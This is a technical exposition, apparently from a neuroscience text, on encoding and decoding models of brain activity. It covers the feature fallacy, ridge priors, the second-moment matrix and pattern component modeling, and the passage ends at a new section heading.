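Among the advantages of encoding models, Naselaris and colleagues stress completeness most. They define a complete functional description of a region as a list of all the features it represents, and claim that only encoding models can provide one. A researcher testing one feature space after another can stop when an encoding model reaches the noise ceiling, because no explainable variance is left. Decoding models offer no such stopping point. Even if a decoder recovers one set of features perfectly, an untested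 set might be just as decodable, and the number of possible sets is unlimited.

The value can be decoded perfectly from population B, but that doesn't show whether the population also encodes anything else. The encoding model explains 33 percent of the variation in responses, so two thirds is still unexplained, although the score doesn't show what the missing features are.

The claim is sound, but a description is complete only relative to the experiment. A model that reached the ceiling for grey-scale photographs would not show whether the region also responds to color. It also would not describe differences between neurons that cancel out within a voxel, as differences in preferred orientation largely do in V1. Its list of features would not be unique, because other feature sets could make the same predictions. Naselaris and colleagues say only that a complete description is possible "in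 principle", and current models such as TRIBE are far from providing one.

Many studies also apply a weaker standard, statistical significance. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a 2025 tutorial, treats each feature space as a hypothesis about what some part of the brain represents and tests whether an encoding model based on it predicts activity significantly. A significant prediction shows that the information is present, but it is poor evidence that the features describe the region well. With enough data, the value would predict the responses in population B with high significance, even though no unit there responds in proportion to it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from a significant prediction that a model describes the region well. They recommend testing several models, measuring the share of explainable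 variance each one explains, and comparing the shares statistically.

### What the direction contributes

The two populations show that predicting responses from stimuli is not enough for an encoding model to reveal format. The table gives the variance explained in five tests, all without noise.

| Test | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the value with a linear map | 100% | 100% |
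| Decode whether the value is odd or even with a linear map | 20% | 100% |
| Predict the responses from the value with a linear map | 100% | 33% |
| Predict the responses from the value with any function | 100% | 100% |
| Predict the responses from four yes-or-no features, one per value, with a linear map | 100% | 100% |

An encoding model that can use any function of the value predicts both populations perfectly. For example, a function that outputs 1 when the value is 2 and 0 otherwise reproduces B3. Such a model shows only that the responses depend on the value, which the decoder had already established. A linear model has the same problem if its feature space is too rich. With one yes-or-no feature for each value, a weighted sum can produce any set of four responses, so the model cannot fail in either population.

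A decoder, however, can distinguish the populations if the researcher picks the right variable. No weighted sum of the units in A separates the odd values from the even ones, because the units' responses only rise with the value. In B, the sum of B2 and B4 separates them.

Testing on new values also distinguishes A from B with either kind of model. Suppose the researcher fits the models to the values 0, 1 and 2 and tests them on 3. In A, the encoding model predicts the new responses exactly, and the decoder outputs 3. In B, unit B4 was silent during training, so the encoding model predicts no response from it. A decoder fitted with a ridge penalty gives B4 no weight and outputs 1, the average of the training values.

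The encoding test is stronger because it checks many predictions of a single model. The wavelet hypothesis implies a prediction for every voxel and every photograph, and the linear map has limited ability to correct wrong ones. A decoder for one variable tests one aspect of the activity, so a researcher would need to decode many variables to learn as much. With four values, three suitably chosen variables are enough, such as the value itself, whether it is odd, and whether it is one of the middle two, because every other variable is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. With a thousand photographs, the researcher would need 999 variables.

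The strength of the test therefore depends on how much freedom the map has. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a range of options. At one end, the features must predict the arrangement of the activity patterns without any adjustment. At the other end, each response may be any weighted sum of the features. The ridge penalty is a compromise between the two. Even a linear map can be very permissive when it combines thousands of features.

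The direction of a model does matter when the researcher also wants to know how the brain computes a representation. In a sensory system, signals travel from the stimulus to the response, so only an encoding model can serve as a simplified account of that process. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that such a model should take the raw stimulus as its input. The wavelet model does, because it computes its features from pixels, but the scene-category model relies on labels attached to the photographs in advance. The scene-category model can predict which voxels respond to a street or a forest, but it leaves out how the visual system gets from the image to the category.

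## Why a good fit does not single out one feature set

Encoding models with different features can make exactly the same predictions, so even a model that reaches the noise ceiling does not show that a brain region encodes that model's particular features. In the earlier table of cats and dogs, voxel 3 equals "cat" plus three times "brightness". Suppose another researcher describes each image by the total of the two features (cat + brightness) and their difference (brightness − cat). Voxel 3 is then twice the total plus the difference. For the dark cat, the total is 1 and the difference is −1, so the model predicts the correct response, 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Voxels 1 and 2 are also weighted sums of the new features, so both models explain all the variance.

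For any invertible matrix A, a model with features MA and weights A⁻¹W makes the same predictions as one with features M and weights W, because (MA)(A⁻¹W) = MW. Showing more images does not distinguish these two feature sets, since A also converts one into the other for the new images. More images help only when two feature sets are interchangeable for the images tested so far but not for others.

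Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte explain this geometrically by plotting each voxel's activity profile as a point in a space with one axis per condition. The table has four images, so the space has four dimensions, and "cat" and "brightness" span a plane in it. Least squares finds the point in the plane closest to the measured profile. "Total" and "difference" span the same plane, so the closest point is the same. Regression without a penalty therefore compares the subspaces that feature sets span. The subspaces of larger feature sets tend to overlap more, and with as many independent features as conditions, every model spans the whole space.

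### What a weight prior adds

The weight prior behind ridge regression is a normal distribution around zero. If its variance is σ_w², the weights are independent of one another, and the noise is normal with variance σₙ², the penalty is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by

λ = σₙ² / σ_w².

With this prior, a model specifies which activity profiles are possible and how common each one is. If the features are "cat" and "brightness", their effects vary independently and by the same amount across voxels. If the features are "cat" and "total", the weight on "total" contributes to both effects, so voxels that prefer cats also tend to prefer bright images. The two models span the same plane of profiles but predict different distributions within it.

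Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore regard the prior as part of the hypothesis. In their example from motor cortex, each feature is the response of a unit with one preferred direction of movement, and the prior is that the preferred directions are evenly distributed. A different prior would be a different claim about motor cortex, even with the same features.

The prior removes only some of the ambiguity. The next table shows the predictions for voxel 3 from three feature sets, each fitted to all four images with λ = 1 and no intercept. The rotated set consists of "total" and "difference", each divided by √2, which rotates the original axes by 45 degrees.

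| Image | True response | No penalty, any of the three sets | Ridge, cat and brightness | Ridge, rotated set | Ridge, cat and total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.42 |
| Dark cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Bright dog | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Dark dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty separates "cat and total" from "cat and brightness", but the rotated set still gives the same predictions as the original. This holds for any rotation and any λ. For a stimulus with features m, the ridge prediction for a voxel with training responses u is

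m(MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀu.

A rotation replaces M with MQ and m with mQ, where Q is orthogonal, meaning that QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. The prediction becomes

mQ(QᵀMᵀMQ + λI)⁻¹QᵀMᵀu = mQQᵀ(MᵀM + λI)⁻¹QQᵀMᵀu,

and every QQᵀ cancels. The first step works because λI equals Qᵀ(λI)Q. Intuitively, the prior treats all directions in the space of weights alike, so turning the axes makes no difference to it. (The second-moment matrix provides the general condition for two combinations of features and priors to be equivalent.)

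Kriegeskorte and Douglas show that feature sets can look quite different and still predict the same distribution. One set may contain two correlated features of equal length, and another may contain two uncorrelated features of unequal length. In the example, "cat" and "brightness" are likewise equally long and overlap in the bright cat, while the rotated features do not overlap, and one is about 1.7 times as long as the other.

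### The feature fallacy

Diedrichsen introduced the term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider this mistake somewhat persistent in neuroscience.

Maps of feature weights on the surface of the brain make it especially tempting to assume that the brain uses the features the model was built with. On a map of "cat" and "brightness", voxel 1 has weights of 2 and 0, so it looks like a specialized cat detector. On a map of "total" (cat plus brightness) and "difference" (brightness minus cat), the same voxel has weights of 1 and −1 and looks like a mixture, although both maps describe the data equally well.

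Correlated features can also mislead when the feature set is fixed. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. A model without a face feature might still predict the voxel's response from features describing other things in the scene, if together they indicate a setting where faces tend to appear. The weights would then suggest that the voxel encodes those other things.

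### Predicting binary codes from decimal digits

Rotated features predict exactly the same responses as the originals, but a model can also predict responses well when its features are only loosely related to the neural code. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison simulated such a case in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*. Their stimuli were the numbers from 0 to 99,999. The simulated brain region had 17 voxels, one for each binary digit of a number. The encoding model's five features were the number's decimal digits, so the features of 3,497 were 0, 3, 4, 9 and 7.

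The researchers fitted a linear regression for every voxel on 90 percent of the numbers, then predicted the binary pattern of each remaining number. They ranked all 10,000 test patterns by their distance from each prediction. On average, the correct pattern was closer than about 70 percent of the candidates, compared with 50 percent for guessing (p < .0001). The region contained only binary digits, but the usual reasoning would conclude from this result that it encodes decimal digits.

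The model succeeds because decimal and binary digits are systematically related, although not linearly. The leading binary digit is 1 for numbers of 65,536 or more, whose first decimal digit is always at least 6. Over the whole range, a linear regression on the decimal digits explains about 68 percent of the variance of the leading binary digit, but only 3 percent of the variance of the last one, which indicates whether the number is odd. A model can thus capture the approximate size of a number without sharing the code's features.

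Popov and coworkers apply the argument to a study by Fernandino and others, who had people rate words for their association with color, motion, sound, shape and action. An encoding model based on the ratings predicted brain activity for new words with a mean accuracy of 61 percent. Fernandino and coworkers inferred that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor attributes. But the brain might instead encode which words tend to occur together. Such words often have similar ratings, so the ratings would still predict the activity. The result does count against an arbitrary code, in which a word's activity pattern has no systematic relation to the ratings, because the model could not then have predicted the patterns for new words.

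The simulation is a weaker objection than the feature fallacy, because more demanding tests would show that the decimal model is wrong. The simulated data had no noise, so a correct model could have predicted every pattern exactly. The decimal model's predictions were, on average, closer to about 3,000 wrong candidates than to the right one. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, reports three simulations in which models reached high accuracy despite systematic differences between their features and the simulated code, but their predictions still deviated systematically from the true patterns. A researcher could look for such deviations in real data, although noise would make them harder to find. This test could not detect rotated features, because they would produce no such deviations.

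### Why rival models are necessary

Taking the decimal model's tiny p-value as evidence that the model is right would be an example of the single-model-significance fallacy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas compare this mistake to concluding from a significant linear correlation that two variables are linearly related, when the correlation shows only that they are related. A model with many fitted weights can reach significance even if it is a poor account of the region.

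Comparing models is more informative, but the choice of models matters. Popov and coworkers argue that a model of word meaning should be compared with other models of meaning. Outperforming a model of how the words look on the screen would provide little evidence about which account of meaning is right. In the simulation, a model with binary digits as features would have predicted every pattern perfectly and outperformed the decimal model. But in a regression without a regularization penalty, any invertible linear mixture of the binary digits would have done just as well, so even this comparison would not have identified the individual features.

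Popov and coworkers therefore also suggest experiments that change how people use a feature, for instance by priming them to give more weight to color. If this changed how well a color-based model performed, it would be stronger evidence that the brain uses color. They knew of no study that had done this.

### The same ambiguity in decoders

Decoding has the same problem. If linear decoders can recover "cat" and "brightness" perfectly, weighted sums of their outputs can recover "total", "difference" or any other linear combination of the two. More than one set of voxel weights may also decode the same variable, as with the two ways of decoding "cat" from the earlier table. A decoder's accuracy therefore doesn't show which variables are basic or which voxels a downstream neuron would use.

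The ambiguity is more serious when researchers interpret the shape of a decoder's output. To study orientation, for example, they may describe each stimulus by a set of "channels", each with a tuning curve that peaks at one orientation. They fit an encoding model that predicts voxel responses from the channels, then invert it to estimate channel responses from new brain activity. The resulting curve often looks like a neuron's tuning curve.

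*Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* argues that the reconstructed curve reflects the channels the researcher chose. If the channel responses M are replaced with MA, where A is an invertible matrix, the fitted weights change from W to A⁻¹W, and inverting the model gives back MA. In one demonstration, channels with two peaks produced a reconstruction with two peaks, although the simulated population had single-peaked tuning. A Bayesian analysis with the same channels recovered a single peak because it estimated the stimulus instead of the channel responses.

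Defenders of the method reply in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* that the results are not arbitrary if the researcher has good reasons for the model. They consider the method most useful for comparing response profiles between conditions. This is reasonable, since two profiles that differ in one set of channels also differ after any invertible change of channels. But the shape of the difference may change, so a sharper curve is not by itself evidence of more sharply tuned neurons.

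### What an encoding result can still establish

A good fit supports a claim about a subspace or, with a weight prior, about a distribution of activity profiles. It can also refute hypotheses that predict a different subspace or distribution. When Kay and colleagues identified photographs from brain activity, their wavelet model did better than a model without orientation or stripe width. This result holds under any rotation of the wavelet features, because the simpler model lacks information that the wavelets contain. But the fit alone does not favor the wavelets over a rotated set that mixes them.

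The argument for encoding models as tests of format also holds, as long as format means what a linear readout can extract. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that, with normally distributed noise, a linear decoder can read any given variable equally well from either of two populations with the same second moment. This is true whichever features are used to describe the populations.

Many claims in the literature are only about whole feature spaces. According to *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, significant prediction suggests that the information in the features correlates with a voxel's activity. Comparing wavelets with scene categories can support a claim of this kind without determining which individual wavelets are basic.

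### Assumptions that single out axes

Defenders of feature-based interpretation can also use evidence from outside the regression. Long before anyone fitted wavelets to fMRI data, physiologists had found neurons in V1 that respond most strongly to particular orientations. Wavelets therefore describe the individual neurons better than an arbitrary rotation of the wavelet features does, even if both predict the voxels equally well.

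Their best reply is that features can be identifiable if the weights are not normally distributed. A V1 neuron usually responds to only one part of the visual field, so most of its weights on a set of positions would be close to zero. Such weights are called sparse, and a rotation destroys this sparsity. For example, a voxel with weights of 3 and 0 would have weights of about 2.1 and −2.1 after a 45-degree rotation. The sum of the squares is 9 in both cases, so ridge regression penalizes them equally. The sum of the absolute values rises from 3 to about 4.2, so a penalty on absolute values favors the original axes.

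Researchers can also use this idea to find axes without choosing features in advance. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* describes a method that models each voxel's response as a weighted sum of a few shared response patterns, or components. The method picks the components whose weights across voxels are furthest from a normal distribution. Mixtures of independent variables are closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal axes are likely to be the unmixed ones.

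*Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* reports that six components inferred from voxel responses explained over 80 percent of the noise-corrected variance in human auditory cortex responses to 165 natural sounds. According to *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, two of these components reflect the frequencies in a sound, two reflect its patterns of modulation, one is highly selective for speech, and one is highly selective for music. One of the modulation components is also selective for pitch. That such recognizable categories emerged from the voxel responses is good evidence that the components are meaningful, but the 80 percent figure is not, because any invertible mixture of the six would explain just as much variance.

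The method still depends on the assumption that the underlying weights are not normally distributed. If they are, it has no basis for preferring one rotation over another, though it may still return a set of axes. Averaging many neurons within a voxel pushes the weights toward a normal distribution. The data may also support only a small number of components. In *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, a search for three components gave stable results, but searching for more added only unstable components that were hard to interpret.

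Whether the axes matter for the brain depends partly on its wiring. A neuron that receives input from the whole population can read out a mixture of features as easily as a single feature. If it receives input from only a few cells, what it can read out depends on which features those cells carry.

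## The second-moment matrix and pattern component modeling

For a neuron that receives input from a whole population, it makes no difference which cell has which activity profile, or which features a researcher uses to describe the profiles. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that what such a neuron can read out depends on the second-moment matrix,

G = UUᵀ/P,

where U is the matrix of true responses and P the number of channels. Each entry G_ik is the inner product of the activity patterns for conditions i and k, divided by P.

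In the table of cats and dogs, the pattern for the bright cat is (2, 1, 4) and the pattern for the dark cat is (2, 0, 1). Their inner product is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 8, and dividing by the three voxels gives 8/3. The full matrix, multiplied by 3 to avoid fractions, is:

| 3G | Bright cat | Dark cat | Bright dog | Dark dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 21 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Dark cat | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
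| Bright dog | 13 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Dark dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some researchers subtract each pattern's mean across voxels before computing G. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte do not, because a region's overall activity might encode something like stimulus intensity, and a downstream neuron could use that information too.

### How strongly a feature can be read out

Suppose a downstream neuron is to read out a feature f, which has one value per condition. For "cat", f could be 1 for the two cats and −1 for the two dogs. The neuron weights the channels by v, so its responses to the conditions are Uv, and the difference that the feature makes to these responses is fᵀUv. If the noise is normal and independent, with variance σ² in every channel, the noise in this difference has variance σ²(fᵀf)(vᵀv). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

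S = (fᵀUv)² / (σ² fᵀf vᵀv).

For weights of a given length, the numerator is largest when v points in the same direction as Uᵀf. Substituting v = Uᵀf gives the best ratio that any linear readout can reach,

S_max = fᵀUUᵀf / (σ² fᵀf) = (P/σ²) × fᵀGf / fᵀf.

The formula depends on the responses only through G. Its last fraction, fᵀGf/fᵀf, is the signal power of the feature. From the table, 3fᵀGf is 20 for "cat" and 40 for "brightness" (coded as 1 for bright images and −1 for dark ones), so brightness has twice the signal power of "cat" in this population. Without noise, both variables can be decoded perfectly, so a noise-free decoding test would not reveal this difference.

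S measures the average difference between cats and dogs, and a decoder also has to handle everything else that changes the responses. But its errors depend on G as well. If two populations have the same number of channels and the same G, one is a rotation of the other in the space of possible activity patterns. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of normal noise with equal variance in every channel. With such noise, any decoder for one population, linear or nonlinear, has a rotated counterpart for the other with the same error rate.

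Real recordings violate the assumption about noise because neighboring voxels share it. Researchers therefore prewhiten the data, which means estimating the noise covariance and transforming the channels until their noise is roughly independent and equal. In the earlier example of imagined hand movements, the average patterns for the two hands differ by 3 in voxel 1 and by 0 in voxel 2. Dividing each voxel by its own noise level gives a squared distance of 8.8 between the patterns. Prewhitening with the full covariance raises it to 21.4, and this increase let the classifier improve from 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

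### When two feature sets are the same hypothesis

An encoding model with a weight prior predicts a particular G. The model states that U = MW, so

UUᵀ/P = M(WWᵀ/P)Mᵀ.

If the weights of each channel come from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Ω, the expected value of WWᵀ/P is Ω, and the prediction is

G = MΩMᵀ.

Ordinary ridge regression assumes that Ω is a multiple of the identity matrix, so its prediction is proportional to MMᵀ.

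Two combinations of features and priors are the same hypothesis if they predict the same G, that is, if

M₁Ω₁M₁ᵀ = M₂Ω₂M₂ᵀ.

The rotated features of the earlier example meet this condition, because MQQᵀMᵀ equals MMᵀ. "Cat and total" gave different ridge predictions from "cat and brightness" because ridge regression used a prior of independent weights with equal variance for both. The two hypotheses become identical if the prior for "cat and total" instead gives the weight on "cat" a variance of 2, the weight on "total" a variance of 1, and the two weights a covariance of −1.

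The conversion also works in reverse. For any G, multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the columns of a matrix M such that G = MMᵀ. So a researcher can start from a predicted G, without naming any features, and test it with ridge regression.

### The two populations compared

G also accounts for the difference between the two populations that represented the values 0 to 3. In population A every unit responded in proportion to the value, and in population B each unit responded to one value only. For a fair comparison, suppose that both have the same number of units. (Copying every unit of A does not change its G, which is an average over channels.) Subtracting each unit's mean over the four values, and scaling the responses so that both matrices have a total variance of 3 on the diagonal, gives:

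| | A: 0 | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.35 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.35 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **1** | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **2** | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| **3** | −1.35 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

For the value itself, f is (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and fᵀf is 5. In A, fᵀGf is 15, so the signal power is 3. In B, fᵀGf is 5 and the signal power is 1. With equal noise, a downstream neuron could read the value from A with three times the signal power. Other variables are easier to read from B:

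| Variable | Signal power in A | Signal power in B |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 3 | 1 |
| Odd or even | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Middle two or outer two | 0 | 1 |

The encoding and decoding scores both depend on the signal power. In noiseless data, a single-feature encoding model explains a share of the variance equal to the feature's signal power divided by the total variance. For the value, this share is 3/3 in A and 1/3 in B, matching the 100 and 33 percent found earlier. The decoding ratio S_max instead divides the same signal power by the noise variance per channel.

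If a researcher knew the signal power of every possible feature, G would follow. Setting f to 1 for condition i and to −1 for condition k gives the squared distance between their patterns,

d_ik = (u_i − u_k)(u_i − u_k)ᵀ/P = G_ii − 2G_ik + G_kk,

where u_i is row i of U. In A, the distance is 0.6 between neighboring values and 5.4 between 0 and 3. In B, it is 2 for every pair. Once the mean pattern serves as the origin, these distances determine the whole matrix, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with them directly.

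Decoding all six pairs would thus reveal as much about the geometry as fitting encoding models. The difference between testing one variable and testing the whole geometry is therefore larger than the difference between decoding and encoding. An encoding model with the value as its only feature is a hypothesis about the whole geometry, because it predicts zero signal power for every variable uncorrelated with the value. This prediction fails in population B.

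Percent correct discards information about separation because it reduces the classifier's output on each trial to right or wrong. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore see little use for decoding in comparing complete models.

### How pattern component modeling works

Pattern component modeling (PCM) tests a predicted second-moment matrix, G, against data without estimating weights for individual voxels. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues developed it in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* (2011) to compare correlations between activity patterns across brain regions. The ordinary correlation is affected by noise and the choice of voxels, which can both differ widely between regions. *Pattern component modeling* (Diedrichsen, Yokoi and Arbuckle, 2018) describes a later version for comparing hypotheses about representations.

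PCM starts with a generative model, a statistical account of how the measurements arise:

Y = ZU + XB + E.

Y contains N measurements from each of P voxels. For example, five finger movements measured once in each of eight runs give N = 40. Z assigns each measurement to a condition, XB captures nuisance effects such as each voxel's average in each run, and E is the noise. The columns of U are the true activity profiles, which the model assumes come from a normal distribution with mean zero and second moment sG, where s is the signal strength. The noise is normal with variance σ², and the model treats voxels as independent after prewhitening.

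An encoding analysis would now estimate the profile of every voxel through its weights. PCM averages over all possible profiles instead, weighting each by its probability under the hypothesis:

p(Y | G, s, σ²) = ∫ p(Y | U, σ²) p(U | G, s) dU.

The result is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the hypothesis as a whole. Because signal and noise are both normal, the integral has an exact solution. Apart from the nuisance effects, the measurements of each voxel follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

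V = sZGZᵀ + σ²I,

and the log-likelihood of all the data is

log p = −½ [NP log 2π + P log |V| + trace(YᵀV⁻¹Y)],

with a further term to correct for removing the nuisance effects.

Suppose two finger movements are each measured once. One hypothesis predicts unrelated patterns for the two fingers, so G has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The other predicts similar patterns, so the 0s become 0.9. Let s and σ² both be 1, so that V has 2 on the diagonal under both hypotheses. A voxel with responses of 2 and 1 raises the log-likelihood of "similar" relative to "unrelated" by 0.36, and a voxel with responses of 2 and −1 lowers it by 0.77. PCM sums these differences over all voxels to get the log Bayes factor. Researchers usually count a value above 1 as positive evidence.

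PCM still has two parameters to fit, s and σ². They depend on things like head movement and carry no information about the representation, so PCM uses the values that make the data most likely, separately for each person and each model. An encoding model with five features and 160 voxels would have 800 weights to fit. PCM has the same two parameters however many features the hypothesis uses, so it can directly compare a model with three features to one with 3,000, without held-out data.

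This applies to fixed models, which predict G completely except for its scale. The PCM toolbox's *Introduction* points out that most encoding models are equivalent to fixed models, because they use a single ridge penalty for all their features. PCM can also test more flexible hypotheses. In a component model, G is a weighted sum of several matrices,

G = Σ exp(θ_h) G_h,

where the exponential keeps the weights positive. If a region represents color and orientation, for example, the researcher can estimate how strongly it represents each. The model assumes that a voxel's tuning to color reveals nothing about its tuning to orientation. When that is implausible, a feature model, which adds up the feature matrices before computing G, can allow the two to be related.

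A free model requires only that G be a possible second-moment matrix. It has K(K + 1)/2 parameters for K conditions and is mainly used to estimate the noise ceiling. Fitting it to all participants' data gives an upper bound on the likelihood that any model could reach. Fitting it to all participants but one and evaluating it on the remaining one gives a lower bound. Models with extra parameters need the same kind of cross-validation. A predicted G can be carried over from one brain to another in this way, but an encoding model's voxel weights cannot, because the voxels of different brains have no natural pairing.

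Diedrichsen and colleagues say that PCM's most controversial assumption is probably that activity profiles are normally distributed. They argue that G determines what linear readouts can extract even if the profiles are not normal. This justifies studying G, but the likelihood is still incorrect when the profiles are not normal, so PCM may lose some statistical power.

### How the methods perform in simulations

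Ridge-penalized encoding, PCM and RSA all test predictions about G, so they should usually favor the same hypothesis. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte checked this with simulated data, for which they knew the right answer, based on three real fMRI designs. The first design had five finger movements and the second had 31 combinations of fingers, each with two competing models. The third had 96 images and seven competing models, each a layer of a deep neural network for object recognition.

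The simulations produced 3,000 data sets for each combination of experiment, setting and model, by drawing activity profiles from the G that the model predicted. Each data set had eight runs and 160 voxels, with independent normal noise. Each method was then used to choose between the true model and each alternative, where guessing would be right half the time.

Encoding models without a penalty did best with only a few features (the two, three or five strongest dimensions of each model, depending on the experiment). Adding more features made the choice between models less accurate. When the models were saturated, with as many features as the design could distinguish, accuracy fell to chance because all the models spanned the same space. With a ridge penalty, accuracy increased as features were added.

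The measure used to score predictions also affected model selection. Without a penalty, R² on held-out data was always negative because the models fitted noise and made predictions that were too extreme. Even with a penalty, selecting models by R² identified the right one less often than selecting by correlation in two of the experiments. Small errors in the strength of the penalty change the scale of the predictions, which strongly affects R² but not correlation. This makes correlation advantageous when choosing between models.

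PCM selected the correct model most often. The table shows its lead, in percentage points, over ridge-penalized encoding scored by correlation and over a form of RSA that accounts for how precisely each distance is measured.

| Simulated experiment | Lead over RSA | Lead over penalized encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Five finger movements | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| 31 finger combinations | 3.01 | 1.17 |
| 96 images | 2.86 | 0.85 |

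Four of the six differences were statistically significant. PCM was expected to come first because the simulated data matched its assumptions exactly, and in that case a theorem by Neyman and Pearson guarantees that comparing likelihoods is the most powerful test. Its leads were small, however, so a researcher who would rather map weights across the brain or inspect distances between conditions loses little accuracy, provided the encoding model has a suitable penalty. The simulations do not show which method is most accurate when voxels share noise or the profiles are not normally distributed.

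### Finger movements in motor cortex

The finger simulations follow *Hand use predicts the structure of representations in sensorimotor cortex* (Ejaz, Hamada and Diedrichsen, 2015), in which six people pressed keys with individual fingers of both hands during fMRI. The analysis covered primary motor cortex and the neighboring primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and muscles.

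The maps of finger activity in motor cortex were stable within each person but very different between people. Patterns for the same finger correlated on average at 0.64 between two halves of one person's data, but at only 0.10 between people. The distances between the patterns, however, correlated at 0.91 between people. The thumb's pattern was the most distinct, and the little finger's pattern was closer to the thumb's than the middle or ring finger's was. An analysis of individual voxels could not have found this shared structure, because it is present in the second-moment matrix G and mostly absent from the maps.

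Ejaz and colleagues tested two main explanations. Under the hand-usage model, fingers that often move together in everyday life have similar patterns. They derived its predictions from recordings of six other people who wore motion-sensing gloves during several hours of ordinary activity. Under the muscle model, fingers have similar patterns if moving them requires similar muscles. To derive this model's predictions, they recorded muscle activity in the hand and forearm with 14 electrodes while seven people performed the task.

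The original comparison used RSA. The hand-usage model predicted the distances in motor cortex better in 15 of 19 hemispheres, including those of a second group of seven people scanned at higher resolution. In a further experiment, eight people pressed all 31 combinations of five fingers, and the hand-usage model did better in all eight people.

Diedrichsen and colleagues later used PCM to compare the two models of single-finger movements, with data from seven people. Both were fixed models, so only their signal and noise parameters needed fitting. The data favored the hand-usage model in all seven people, with an average log Bayes factor of 81.56. Taken literally, this means the data are about 10³⁵ times as probable under the hand-usage model. That figure is probably too high, because PCM treats voxels as independent and prewhitening rarely removes all the noise they share. The agreement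 across all seven people is more convincing than the size of the average.

The hand-usage model fell short of the lower noise ceiling, so the patterns have some consistent structure that it does not explain. A component model that combined hand usage with muscle activity predicted left-out participants' data no better than hand usage alone.

Ejaz and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that motor cortex represents movements rather than muscles. Their muscle model assumes that motor cortex represents each muscle independently. In the formula G = MΩMᵀ, this means that M is the muscle activity for each finger and Ω is the identity matrix. The model could have failed because of either M or Ω. If the cortex has overlapping representations of muscles that often work together, Ω is not the identity, and the same muscle features could predict the measured G. With 14 muscle channels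 and only five fingers, some choice of Ω would fit any G, as long as the five muscle patterns are linearly independent. The data count against independently represented muscles and favor an account in which everyday use shapes the representation, whether of muscles or of movements.

PCM can also estimate the correlation between activity patterns while allowing for noise. Moving a finger evokes a strong pattern in the motor cortex on the opposite side of the body and a weak one on the same side. Diedrichsen and colleagues asked whether the weak patterns are scaled-down copies of the strong ones. The ordinary correlation between matching patterns averaged 0.28, but noise lowers it. A feature model with a shared pattern for each finger gave a correlation of 1 in 11 of 12 hemispheres. Estimates were lower when the model allowed each finger its own signal strength. The researchers preferred the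 simpler model because it was less biased in a simulation. But the true correlation in that simulation was 1, so a method that overestimates correlations would also have done well. The weak patterns are therefore probably close to scaled-down copies of the strong ones, but they may not be exact copies.

### What the second-moment matrix leaves out

G omits where the channels are and which channel does what, which is why it can be compared between people. It also omits how the information is distributed among individual units. For example, population B has the same G as population C below, where negative numbers are responses below baseline.

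| Value | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In both populations, every pattern has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. PCM, RSA and ridge regression therefore cannot distinguish B from C, even though the difference would be obvious in single-unit recordings. The populations differ in higher moments of the distribution of activity profiles, which describe, for example, whether a few units respond strongly or many respond weakly.

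A neuron with access to all four units can detect the value 2 equally well in both populations. In B, it gives B3 a weight of 1 and the other units a weight of 0. In C, it uses weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Both readouts output 1 for the value 2 and 0 for the other values, and both pass on the same amount of noise.

A neuron that receives input from only one unit can detect the value 2 in B if it is connected to B3, but it cannot do so in C, because no single unit there distinguishes 2 from all the other values. However, C2 alone separates the odd values from the even ones, which no single unit in B can do. Real neurons are an intermediate case, since they receive input from many cells but not all of them.

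The equivalence also depends on the noise. A neuron's responses usually vary more from trial to trial when it fires at a higher rate, so the noise would be concentrated in the active unit in B but spread over several units in C. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte recommend analyzing the square root of firing rates, which makes the noise more nearly equal. But the resulting G then describes the transformed activity. If a downstream neuron adds up the original firing rates, some features might be easier or harder for it to read than we would predict from this G.

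## Representational similarity analysis and comparing models

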